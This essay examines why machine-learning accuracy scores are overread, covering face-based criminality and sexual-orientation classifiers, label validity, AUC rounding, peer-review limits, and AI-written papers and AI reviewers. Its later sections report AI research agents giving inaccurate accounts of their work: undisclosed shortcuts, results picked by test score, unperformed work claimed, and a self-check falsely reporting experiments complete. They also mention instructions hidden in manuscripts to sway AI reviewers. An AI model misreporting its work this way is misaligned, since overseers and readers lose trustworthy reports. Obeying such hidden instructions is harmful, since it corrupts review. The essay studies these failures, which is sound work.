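Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They labelled 730 of the photographs criminal, of which 330 came from police notices of wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. The other 1,126, labelled non-criminal, came from the internet. Wu and Zhang cropped every picture to the face, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels.

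Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier and tested them with ten-fold cross-validation. A neural network did best, with 89.51% accuracy and an AUC of 0.95, while calling every man non-criminal would have been 61% accurate. Wu and Zhang concluded that their results "empirically establish the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality". They also proposed a law of normality, under which law-abiding people's faces resemble one another more than criminals' faces do.

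A simpler explanation is that the classifier learned to distinguish the sources of the photographs. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) points out that every criminal's picture came from the police and every other picture from the internet, so any consistent difference between the two sources could serve as a shortcut, as with the COVID-19 images. In their reply to critics, Wu and Zhang say that most of the non-criminal photographs were taken for the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. People have more reason to look approachable in a photograph for an employer's website than in one for a government identity card.

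Critics suggested that the network had learned to detect faint smiles, because the facial measurements fit that explanation. In the criminals' photographs, the upper lip was more curved, the inner corners of the eyes were closer together, and lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth formed a narrower angle. A smile pulls the corners of the mouth apart, which widens that angle and flattens the lip.

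Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for obvious expressions, though not for very slight ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, even when prompted to look for them, and thought these faces looked only somewhat more relaxed. This weakens the claim about smiling, but relaxation is also an expression, and it could easily depend on who took the picture and why.

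The researchers had tried to rule out errors before publishing. In one check, they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the classifiers, and accuracy fell to 48%. They took this to mean that only an "intrinsic separability" of the two groups could explain the original score. The check is evidence against the idea that the models had memorised a small dataset. But shuffling the labels also breaks their link with the source of the photographs, so a network that relied entirely on the source would show the same drop in accuracy.

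In another check, Wu and Zhang added random noise to the pictures to drown out any traces of particular cameras, and the network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%. The remaining accuracy probably did not come from camera traces, but it could have come from facial expressions, since a relaxed mouth is still visible through noise.

They also conceded that they had no information about the men's income or education, and expected the classifier's accuracy to fall if they could take these into account. They called it "a serious oversight" to have accepted court convictions as the truth. And they opposed any practical use of the method, calculating that if 0.36% of men are criminals, a man whom the classifier flags has only a 4.4% chance of being one. This calculation addresses the fear that the police might adopt the classifier, but it doesn't help settle whether criminals' faces differ, because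 a rare trait could still be linked to the face.

A later paper by Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy, but its two sets of photographs were even less comparable. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the "criminal" pictures were printed police mugshots digitised with a single model of camera, while the "non-criminal" pictures showed live people photographed with various cameras. They also note that the mugshots had always been grey, whereas the other pictures had started in colour, and that the two sets came in different file formats. Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that such differences might have helped the classifier "slightly". They reported using 5,000 mugshots, but the public page for the database that Bowyer and colleagues identify lists only 3,248. One of the two researchers later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed with the journal to retract the paper.

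### Dating profiles and hormones

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's study of sexual orientation, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018, avoided the worst of these problems. Their photographs of gay and straight people came from the same US dating website. They used 35,326 pictures of white users and labeled each person by the sex of the partners their profile sought. An existing face-recognition network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression predicted the label from those numbers.

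Given one picture each of a gay person and a straight person, the model correctly identified which was gay in 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women. With five pictures of each person, its accuracy rose to 91% and 83%. People who judged the same pictures were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

The 91% is an AUC, not an accuracy, though many newspaper readers probably took it to mean that the model would be right about nine people in ten. In *Author Note*, a long reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang work out what the figure means for 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. Among the 100 men to whom the model gives the highest probabilities of being gay, 47 are gay.

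The dispute was mainly about the cause. Wang and Kosinski argued that gay men's faces tend to be more feminine and lesbians' faces more masculine. They linked this to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that unusual hormone levels in the womb affect both a person's face and their later sexual orientation. In an early version of the paper, quoted by The Conversation, they said the results gave "strong support" to the theory, but in the published version they say only that the results are consistent with it.

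Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that the model had picked up how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about such things as make-up, glasses and beards. They then used the answers to guess which of two women was lesbian and which was straight. Guessing that the woman who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither wore it, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about matters such as hair length and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the model's 71%. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

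Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had similar explanations for the men. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than gay men of that age to have a beard, moustache or goatee, but there was no such gap among men in their forties. Fashion explains this difference between age groups more easily than hormones do. The straight men worked outdoors more often, which might explain their slightly darker skin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also suggested that straight men tend to hold the camera lower, which makes the jaw look larger and the forehead smaller.

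The survey shows that presentation contains enough information to produce a score like the network's. But the respondents were not the people in the photographs, so the survey can't establish that the network used that information.

Kosinski and Wang reply that their network was originally trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, so it should rely on features that do not change. They also report that the outline of the face alone scored over 70% for men and over 60% for women, and that the model did about as well on Facebook photographs. But people choose their Facebook pictures too, and an outline changes with the camera angle. The network was also more sensitive to passing features than Kosinski and Wang assume. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the researcher Tom White used its output to tell happy faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy.

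In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis from the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2019) tested some of these explanations on 20,910 new photographs from dating websites, without restricting race or country. Leuner gave one model only heavily blurred photographs, which keep the main colours but lose the shape of the facial features.

| What the model used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 68% | 77% |
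| Shape of the face only | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred picture | 63% | 72% |

Leuner could predict sexual orientation as well from blurred pictures as from the shape of the face, so the prediction did not require detailed information about the features that hormones are supposed to have altered. The colour and brightness that remain in a blurred picture may reflect make-up, skin, lighting or the background.

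Other results in the thesis contradicted the critics. Head angle did not correlate with sexual orientation, and the models still worked when Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair. Changing a person's make-up, glasses or beard did not change the prediction either, but that test used only the portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves. Leuner concludes that the photographs contain a good deal of information about orientation, but leaves open how much comes from the face itself and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

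Kosinski and Wang list the thesis as a successful replication, along with a 2022 paper by another researcher named Wang, *Presentation in self-posted facial images can expose sexual orientation*. The thesis replicates the prediction but not the explanation, and the 2022 paper's title attributes the result to presentation. Kosinski and Wang now say that their study was never about the origins of sexual orientation, but they still call its agreement with prenatal hormone theory "additional support for the validity of our findings". If the findings and the theory are used to support each other, the argument needs outside evidence that the difference lies in the face.

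Their warning about privacy does not depend on this. A government that wanted to identify gay people could use the software whether it relied on jaws or eyeshadow. The score is reasonable evidence that photographs people post of themselves can be used to predict their orientation at least somewhat better than chance, but it is much weaker evidence about hormones.

In 2024 Kosinski and two co-authors tried to predict political views from photographs taken under controlled conditions, with limits on grooming, expression and posture. The predictions correlated with people's actual views at 0.22, accounting for about 5% of the variation. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) suspect that even this correlation came from a slight tilt of the head, though they did not measure the tilt. Their reason is that the features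 that mattered most, the eyebrows, nostrils, lips and jaw, all look different when the head tilts. They also say that head tilt and camera angle gave the strongest signal in the study of sexual orientation, but Leuner's measurements do not support this.

### What the labels measure

Even if the photographs were perfectly comparable, the labels might not measure what they are supposed to measure. The extent to which a label or score does so is called its construct validity. Psychologists routinely have to argue for it, for example by showing that a depression questionnaire detects more than a few days of low mood. Andrews and colleagues find that none of the face studies they examined established construct validity.

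Wu and Zhang's abstract describes the criminals as convicted, but 330 of them, 45% of the group, were wanted suspects from police notices. Hashemi and Hall's data labeled people "criminal" if the police had arrested and photographed them, even though they may never have been convicted.

Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one man. In the first, he has never thought of committing a crime. In the second he has decided to commit one, in the third he has committed it, in the fourth he is in prison, and in the fifth he has served his sentence. A classifier needs a label for each picture. Labelling all five "criminal" implies that some people are born criminals and that their faces show it. Changing the label at a later photograph implies that a decision, an act or a verdict alters the face. And when the law changes, a cannabis user might stop being a criminal overnight without looking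 any different.

A label can be useful without being perfect, as many medical diagnoses are, and convictions do have some connection with crime. But they also depend on whom the police stop, who can afford a good lawyer and how a defendant looks to a court. Suppose judges convict stern-looking men more readily, even though these men commit no more crimes than anyone else. A classifier trained on comparable photographs could then predict convictions from faces, but its score would be evidence about how judges decide.

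The labels in the dating study are better, because people looking for a partner have little reason to misstate whom they want to meet. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that such studies take something social out of its context. They also criticise the division into gay and straight, which leaves out everyone who fits neither category. That omission limits whom the result covers, but it does not make the prediction wrong for people who fit one of the two categories.

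The measure of femininity has a more serious problem, which is that it may have recorded feminine grooming rather than the shape of the face. Wang and Kosinski trained another model to tell men from women and used its output to measure how feminine each face was, but make-up and beards also help a model to tell men from women. Andrews and colleagues call the measure circular, because if a classifier can separate gay from straight faces, a deviation from the typical face of one's sex is already implied. That goes too far, since gay men's faces could have differed from straight men's without looking more like women's.

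Nobody could confirm the diagnoses attached to the autism photographs from Kaggle. The photographs of criminals have a more complicated labeling problem, because researchers could document the source of every label and still be measuring something other than criminality.

### Does technical language persuade?

These examples don't explain why people read too much into a score. Psychologists have added irrelevant technical material to otherwise identical texts to test whether technical presentation itself makes people more willing to believe a claim.

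In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one. Half the explanations also mentioned brain areas, which added nothing to the argument. Mentioning the brain made explanations more satisfying to people without training in neuroscience and to students taking a course in it, but not to neuroscientists. The effect was strongest for the circular explanations.

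Later work supports part of this. In 2015 Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran four experiments with 385 college students and found the effect again, for both good and bad explanations. Adding brain scans to the text had no further effect. Robert Michael and colleagues had already found, in ten experiments with almost 2,000 people, that a picture of a brain did little or nothing to make a claim more convincing. A 2024 meta-analysis by Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found a small overall effect that varied a good deal. The effect was larger for text than for pictures, and larger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was rather than how convincing.

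Mathematics can have a similar effect. In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two research abstracts. He added to one of them a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. On average, participants rated an abstract more highly when it included the equation. The effect appeared among those with degrees in the humanities, social sciences and other fields, but not among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The experiment used only two abstracts and one equation, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

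Few experiments have tested whether adding the words "machine learning" to an otherwise identical report of a scientific finding has the same effect. The closest evidence is about advice, and it is mixed. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people, though professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person does.

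The neuroscience experiments are also an uncertain guide to machine learning. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant brain information persuaded people more than irrelevant information from other natural sciences. This suggests that people were responding to more than technical vocabulary. They may have thought that facts about the brain were the right sort of explanation for behaviour. The experiments did not test whether people think a classifier's accuracy is the right sort of evidence for a claim about faces or wars.

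### Scores just above a round number

Evidence suggests that researchers care how a score looks. Many medical papers describe an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 as "acceptable", 0.8 to 0.9 as "excellent" and anything higher as "outstanding", while others use different words for the same ranges. The boundaries have no scientific basis, and people seem to have chosen them because they are round numbers.

If researchers reported whatever they found, the AUCs across thousands of papers should form a smooth curve, with no jumps at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. To check this, statisticians downloaded the medical database PubMed in July 2022 and used a program to extract 306,888 AUC values from almost 97,000 abstracts. About 214,000 were estimates, and the rest were confidence interval limits. They found too many estimates just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below 0.8.

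One explanation is that researchers who get 0.79 try another set of variables, or drop some patients who lower the score, until they reach 0.80. Another is that journals prefer papers with scores of at least 0.80. But the same pattern appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for their novelty or importance, so journals' preferences probably don't fully explain it. The pattern also appeared when the team counted only the highest value in each abstract.

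Nobody knows exactly what the curve would look like without such adjustments, and the pattern doesn't show that any particular AUC is inflated. The difference between 0.79 and 0.80 is also tiny compared with the effects of leakage or a shortcut. It matters because the same model seems "acceptable" at 0.79 and "excellent" at 0.80, and some authors evidently work to reach the higher score.

### Illusions of understanding

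The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools can leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. They distinguish several such illusions. In an illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist mistakes a model's accurate predictions for an understanding of the cause, for example by treating a classifier's score on dating photographs as support for a theory about hormones. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers think they are examining every plausible hypothesis but consider only those the tools can test. In an illusion of objectivity, they think the tool has no point of view, although its training data and design reflect the choices of particular people.

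The first of these illusions is based on an older experimental result. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people gave high ratings to their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, then lowered those ratings after trying to explain how the devices work. Messeri and Crockett extend this finding to scientists who use AI. Their article makes an argument and does not measure how often scientists fall for any of the illusions.

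A psychological finding replicates if another team repeats the study and gets a similar result, but repeating studies is slow and expensive. In 2023 Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi described in *PNAS* a model that estimated from a paper's text how likely its findings were to replicate. They trained it on 388 papers whose findings other teams had already tried to replicate, then applied it to more than 14,000 others. They treated the estimates as evidence about psychology, concluding, for example, that experiments replicate less often than other kinds of study.

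Crockett, Messeri, Xuechunzi Bai, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised the paper in a letter to the journal. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* recounts their objections that 388 papers were far too few and that the papers the model scored came from different journals and subfields. Aske Mottelson and Dimosthenis Kontogiorgos found that the model relied on writing style, which differs between subfields for reasons unrelated to quality. Authors could also easily change their style if funders began to use the scores.

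Youyou and colleagues rightly tested whether a model trained on one subfield worked on another. The critics answer that every paper in that test came from the same 388, most from prestigious journals and all important enough for somebody to have tried to replicate them. A model can work on such papers and still fail on the thousands that nobody has tried to replicate. More replications would ease the shortage of data, and replicating a random sample of the 14,000 papers would test the estimates directly, but neither would stop authors from adopting the style that the model scores highly.

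## What peer reviewers can and cannot detect

Before a journal accepts a paper, an editor usually sends it to two or three researchers who work on similar questions and asks them to point out its faults. Leading political science journals still published the civil war papers with leakage, and reviewers also approved the stroke models and the 88 EEG papers with invalid tests. Many readers nevertheless take publication as a sign that a paper passed a serious check.

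### What a reviewer receives

Reviewers work mainly from the manuscript. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected the pre-review manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The median manuscript had 8,500 words, four figures and two supplementary files. About three quarters of the submissions included source code. The median was 18 code files, but one paper had 8,285.

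Many fields share much less, and few of the EEG papers linked to any code. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, an article on mistakes in published research, points out that reviewers seldom have the data or code, and realistically wouldn't have time to check them anyway. In a 2018 survey by Publons, a website where researchers record their reviews, the median review time was five hours. That is enough time to read the text closely, compare the tables with the abstract and look up a few references. To rerun the analysis, a reviewer would have to obtain data that may be confidential, install the right software and perhaps train a model for days.

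Reviewers therefore usually trust the authors' account of the raw data, the code and the order of the processing steps. The order is especially hard to judge from a description. Suppose the authors write, "We selected the 50 most informative features and evaluated the classifier with ten-fold cross-validation." This could describe a program that selects the features once, using all the cases, and then splits the data, which lets test data influence the selection. It could also describe a program that splits the data first and selects the features again in each round, using only the training cases. In the code, the two programs may differ only in the position of one line.

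A careful reviewer can ask which program the authors used. But authors who don't know that the order of the steps matters may not remember it, or may describe what they meant to do, so the reviewer has to check the code to be sure.

Anyone who knows what to look for can see other faults, such as most of those in the EEG papers. Reviewers could not see the imputation error in the civil war research, because the 2016 paper never mentioned the missing values.

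### Nine major errors

Researchers can measure how many visible faults reviewers find by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviews mention. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe the best-known experiment of this kind in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They recruited 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and sent them the same three papers during the study. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of academic publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper.

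On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they found most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

Some reviewers probably stopped listing faults once they had found enough to reject the paper. That can't be the main reason the averages are low, because the reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did.

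Reviewers also differed a good deal from one another. In the first paper, the number of major errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had found each error independently with the same probability of 0.29, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. Some reviewers must therefore have been much better at finding errors than others, or have tried much harder. An author's chances depend partly on which reviewers the editor picks.

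Training made little difference. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in scientific publishing, both trained groups at first found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but this advantage was gone six months later. Trained reviewers spent no longer on their reviews but were more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how complete the published papers were.

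The *BMJ* experiment is almost two decades old and tested medical reviewers on errors in medical research. It didn't measure how many reviewers would notice a leak in a cross-validation. One guess is that fewer would notice it than noticed the errors in the experiment, since most *BMJ* reviewers know more about randomisation than about classifiers.

### The same methods with a better result

Reviewers look less critically at a paper whose result they like. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial that Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues published in 2010. They wrote two versions of a report on a clinical trial, one with a positive main finding and one with no difference between the treatments, and sent one version to each of 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Both versions contained five planted errors, according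 to Science News' *Journal bias*, and their methods sections matched word for word.

Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version of a manuscript that reported no difference and 0.41 in the version that reported a positive result. They also scored the methods higher in the positive version, 8.24 against 7.53, and were more likely to recommend that version for publication.

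One could defend the recommendations, since a treatment that works may be more useful to readers than one that doesn't. The other two results are harder to defend, because the errors and the methods were the same whatever the outcome.

An AUC of 0.95 is a positive result, so it may protect a paper in the same way. Nobody in this trial reviewed a classifier, and the effect could be larger or smaller for one. But if reviewers, like developers, look less hard for mistakes when a model does well, errors that raise scores get less scrutiny both before and after submission.

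### Statistical reviewers

Some journals send papers to a statistician as well as to subject experts. *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* (Hardwicke and Goodman, 2020) surveyed editors at 107 leading journals. Specialist statistical review was rare or absent at 34% of the journals. Another 34% used it for 10% to 50% of their articles, and 23% used it for all of them. These shares had hardly changed since a similar survey in 1998.

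Most of the editors thought that statistical review added substantially to ordinary review, and few worried much about delays, costs or finding suitable people, so its low use is surprising. Only 107 of the 364 journals approached gave usable answers, and editors who care about statistics were probably more likely to reply, so specialist review may be rarer overall than in this sample. *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal*, a workshop summary published in 2026, describes a shortage of statistical reviewers and little training for new ones.

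Journals that use statisticians only for some papers have to decide which papers need one. *BMC Medicine* asked its subject reviewers whether they could assess all the statistics themselves or wanted a specialist as well. *How to spot a statistical problem*, an advice article for reviewers without statistical training, points out that this arrangement can fail because a subject expert may know the methods common in one field without knowing the general problems or the latest practice. A reviewer who has never heard of data leakage, for example, will not ask for a specialist to check for it.

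### How much do more reviewers help?

An editor can ask several reviewers instead of relying on one. In the first *BMJ* paper, the average reviewer found 29% of the nine major errors. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 29% chance of finding a particular error, the chance that all three miss it is 0.71³, or about 36%. On average, they would miss about three of the nine errors, and they would find all nine only about 2% of the time. With ten reviewers, the chance that all of them miss a particular error falls to 3%.

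This calculation treats all errors as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of them are visible in the manuscript, where each reviewer has a 0.58 chance of finding each one, and half exist only in the code. One reviewer would still find 29% of the errors on average, but adding reviewers would help much less.

| Reviewers | Errors missed if all are equally visible | Errors missed if half are invisible |
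|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 54% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% |

If each of *n* independent reviewers has a chance *p* of finding an error, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error that leaves no trace in the manuscript, *p* is 0, so every reviewer will miss it, however many there are.

The errors planted in the *BMJ* papers were all in the text, so the 29% figure doesn't measure how well reviewers detect errors that don't appear there. A journal is therefore more likely to catch a misplaced line of code by having one person check the code than by adding any number of manuscript reviewers.

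Reviewers can judge the same manuscript very differently. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues report that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of each other's choices, because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions. Much of the disagreement was probably about how interesting the papers were, so the experiments don't measure how well the committees detected errors.

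### Papers that AI systems write

Errors that reviewers can't see become a bigger problem when no person has done the analysis. AI systems can now choose a question, write the code, run the experiments and write the manuscript. Reviewers for 2025 workshops at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and for the main programme of the language-technology conference ACL, accepted papers that such systems had written with varying amounts of human help. Reviewers can usually ask authors what they did, but the person who submits an AI-written paper may not know how the analysis was done.

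Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that the systems could not have encountered before. The data were strings of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined which strings belonged to the "accept" class. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest a problem.

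In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy between 97% and 100% after using only part of the dataset or testing the model on new data it had generated itself. It had not trained on the test data in those runs. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, apparently to save time, and neither of its papers disclosed this. A reviewer who read only the manuscript would have seen a high score on what looked like the intended dataset.

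The systems also picked results by their test scores. Each one runs several experiments and uses an automatic rating to choose which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave the rating step five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst by their training and validation scores. (A validation set is data kept for choosing between models, so that the test set stays unused.) They then reversed the test scores, so that the weakest candidate appeared to have the best one. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. In Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Roth's experiments on reporting the best of ten models show how much choosing by test score can inflate the reported result, and an automatic system can try far more than ten.

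To see whether anyone could detect such faults, Luo and colleagues built an AI auditor. For each of four kinds of fault, they gathered 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor judged each project first from the paper alone, then again with the code and the logs, which are the automatic record of every step the system took.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
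|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Picking results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half the projects had the fault, and a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. The auditor did hardly better than that when working from the paper alone.

The leakage result is partly due to how the researchers made the examples. Neither system had leaked test data on its own, so they added leaks to the code and adjusted the logs to match. If they left the papers unchanged, the papers contained no evidence of the leaks for the auditor to find. The examples would then be a weak test of how well the auditor reads papers, but they would still fairly represent real leaks, which may also leave no trace in the manuscript.

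The auditor was still unreliable when given logs and code. It flagged 78% of the faulty projects, but also 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be right. An editor could use such warnings to choose which projects a person should inspect, but not to reject papers.

### The 114 papers that failed

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested newer systems on real scientific problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and helped define what a successful paper would have to contain. The 15 problems came from fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work for hours without help, each wrote a paper on every problem.

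None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. A reviewer with only the manuscript could not have confirmed the mismatches between text and code, because that requires seeing the code.

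GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed it every time. A single violation was enough to fail a paper. If a paper had to meet only 90% of the integrity conditions, the three best agents would have passed 13, nine and nine times, but the other six would still have failed on all their papers.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then used this faulty schedule to write a program that checked whether every experiment had finished. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four of the planned experiments had never started.

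*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the same papers and found that most of the integrity failures were inaccurate accounts of what the agents had done, rather than invented results. In typical cases, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Very few of the failures involved results typed directly into the code, which would suggest cheating.

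The team then traced individual numbers in 18 of the papers by hand. Of 211 reported results, 53 had no proper support in the agent's files. Forty-seven of these appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, model or measure. In one paper, the number given for a method's extra computing steps was recorded in the files as a program's running time in seconds. In another, a standard deviation appeared as an average error. The team deliberately included many numbers that a tracing program had already confirmed, so 53 in 211 does not estimate how common the problem is. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers appear in the files but belong to something else.

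A program that only checks whether each reported number appears somewhere in the files will miss most unsupported numbers. In the hand-checked samples, this test accepted between 87% and 95% of them.

The total of 114 also depends on which model is the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, whose own papers did best. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, from a rival company, regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. But Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's models as the cleanest, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead. Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists, and it agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether papers had met their goals. The comparison covered only criticisms, so it could not show whether the judge was too harsh, and it did not test the integrity verdicts. The exact number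 of failures is therefore uncertain, but both judges failed more than half of the 30 papers.

### What AI reviewers catch

Journals and conferences have also begun to use AI for reviewing. The AAAI conference used AI to write reviews of all 22,977 submissions to its 2026 main programme.

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison between AI and human reviewers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of the 82 *Nature*-family papers, some written by the journals' reviewers and some by AI. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made.

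The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. They often misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material spread over several files, or treated trivial matters as serious. Pairs of AI reviewers scored 21% on the study's measure of overlap, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer would probably add less than a second human reviewer.

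Planted errors give a clearer measure of what AI reviewers miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst found 30. These results can't be compared directly with those of *BMJ* reviewers, because the papers and the errors were different. Litvak had also deliberately made the errors harder to find after the models quickly found an easier first set.

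Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and all of them missed the other seven. If the 11 systems in the results had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Litvak had created each of those seven errors by deleting something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. For example, one paper no longer stated that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A careful reader might notice that the statement is missing. But a manuscript with a hidden leak has the same kind of gap, because it leaves out the detail that would reveal the error.

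Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that found more errors tended to make more comments. One version of GPT-5.5 found 66 errors but made 704 comments, or about 70 per paper. An author or editor would have to work out which were right.

False alarms may be less of a problem in other fields. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI reviewers 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, both unaltered and with a total of 357 planted errors. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10% on the unaltered papers, though other AI models made many of the judgements behind those rates.

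The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and the best one in machine learning found 81%. Two smaller models that their developers had trained specifically on conference reviews found less than 3% in either field. The wording of the request mattered for some models, as these results from astrophysics show:

| Model | "Write a referee report" | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
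| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

An editor who knows only that a journal uses "AI review" knows very little about how many errors the review catches. Access to material outside the paper under review made a difference. In astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which had to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of the false statements about them, while no other system found more than 27%.

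### How AI reviewers go wrong

Some AI reviewers write fluent reports without examining the paper closely. In Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two older models read 55 conference manuscripts with 145 planted errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the request included an extra sentence instructing them to verify the contents. When they were also given the figures, they found fewer errors but gave higher scores. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen. The identity of a manuscript's author had no effect on their scores or on the errors they found.

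Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their manuscripts. Even a careless or biased human reviewer would not obey such instructions. Luo and colleagues cite reports that researchers have hidden them in papers, and an experiment in which they often produced favourable reviews.

These experiments mostly test how well AI reviewers read manuscripts. AI reviewers' greater advantage over people may be that they also have time to read the code. Kim and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that quoted a line from a chemistry team's program that passed data to a standard equation solver without first checking that the solver could handle them. The AI reviewer reported that it had made the program crash by giving it a difficult case. In two comments on the same paper, a human reviewer asked for a comparison with another method and asked about a possible application.

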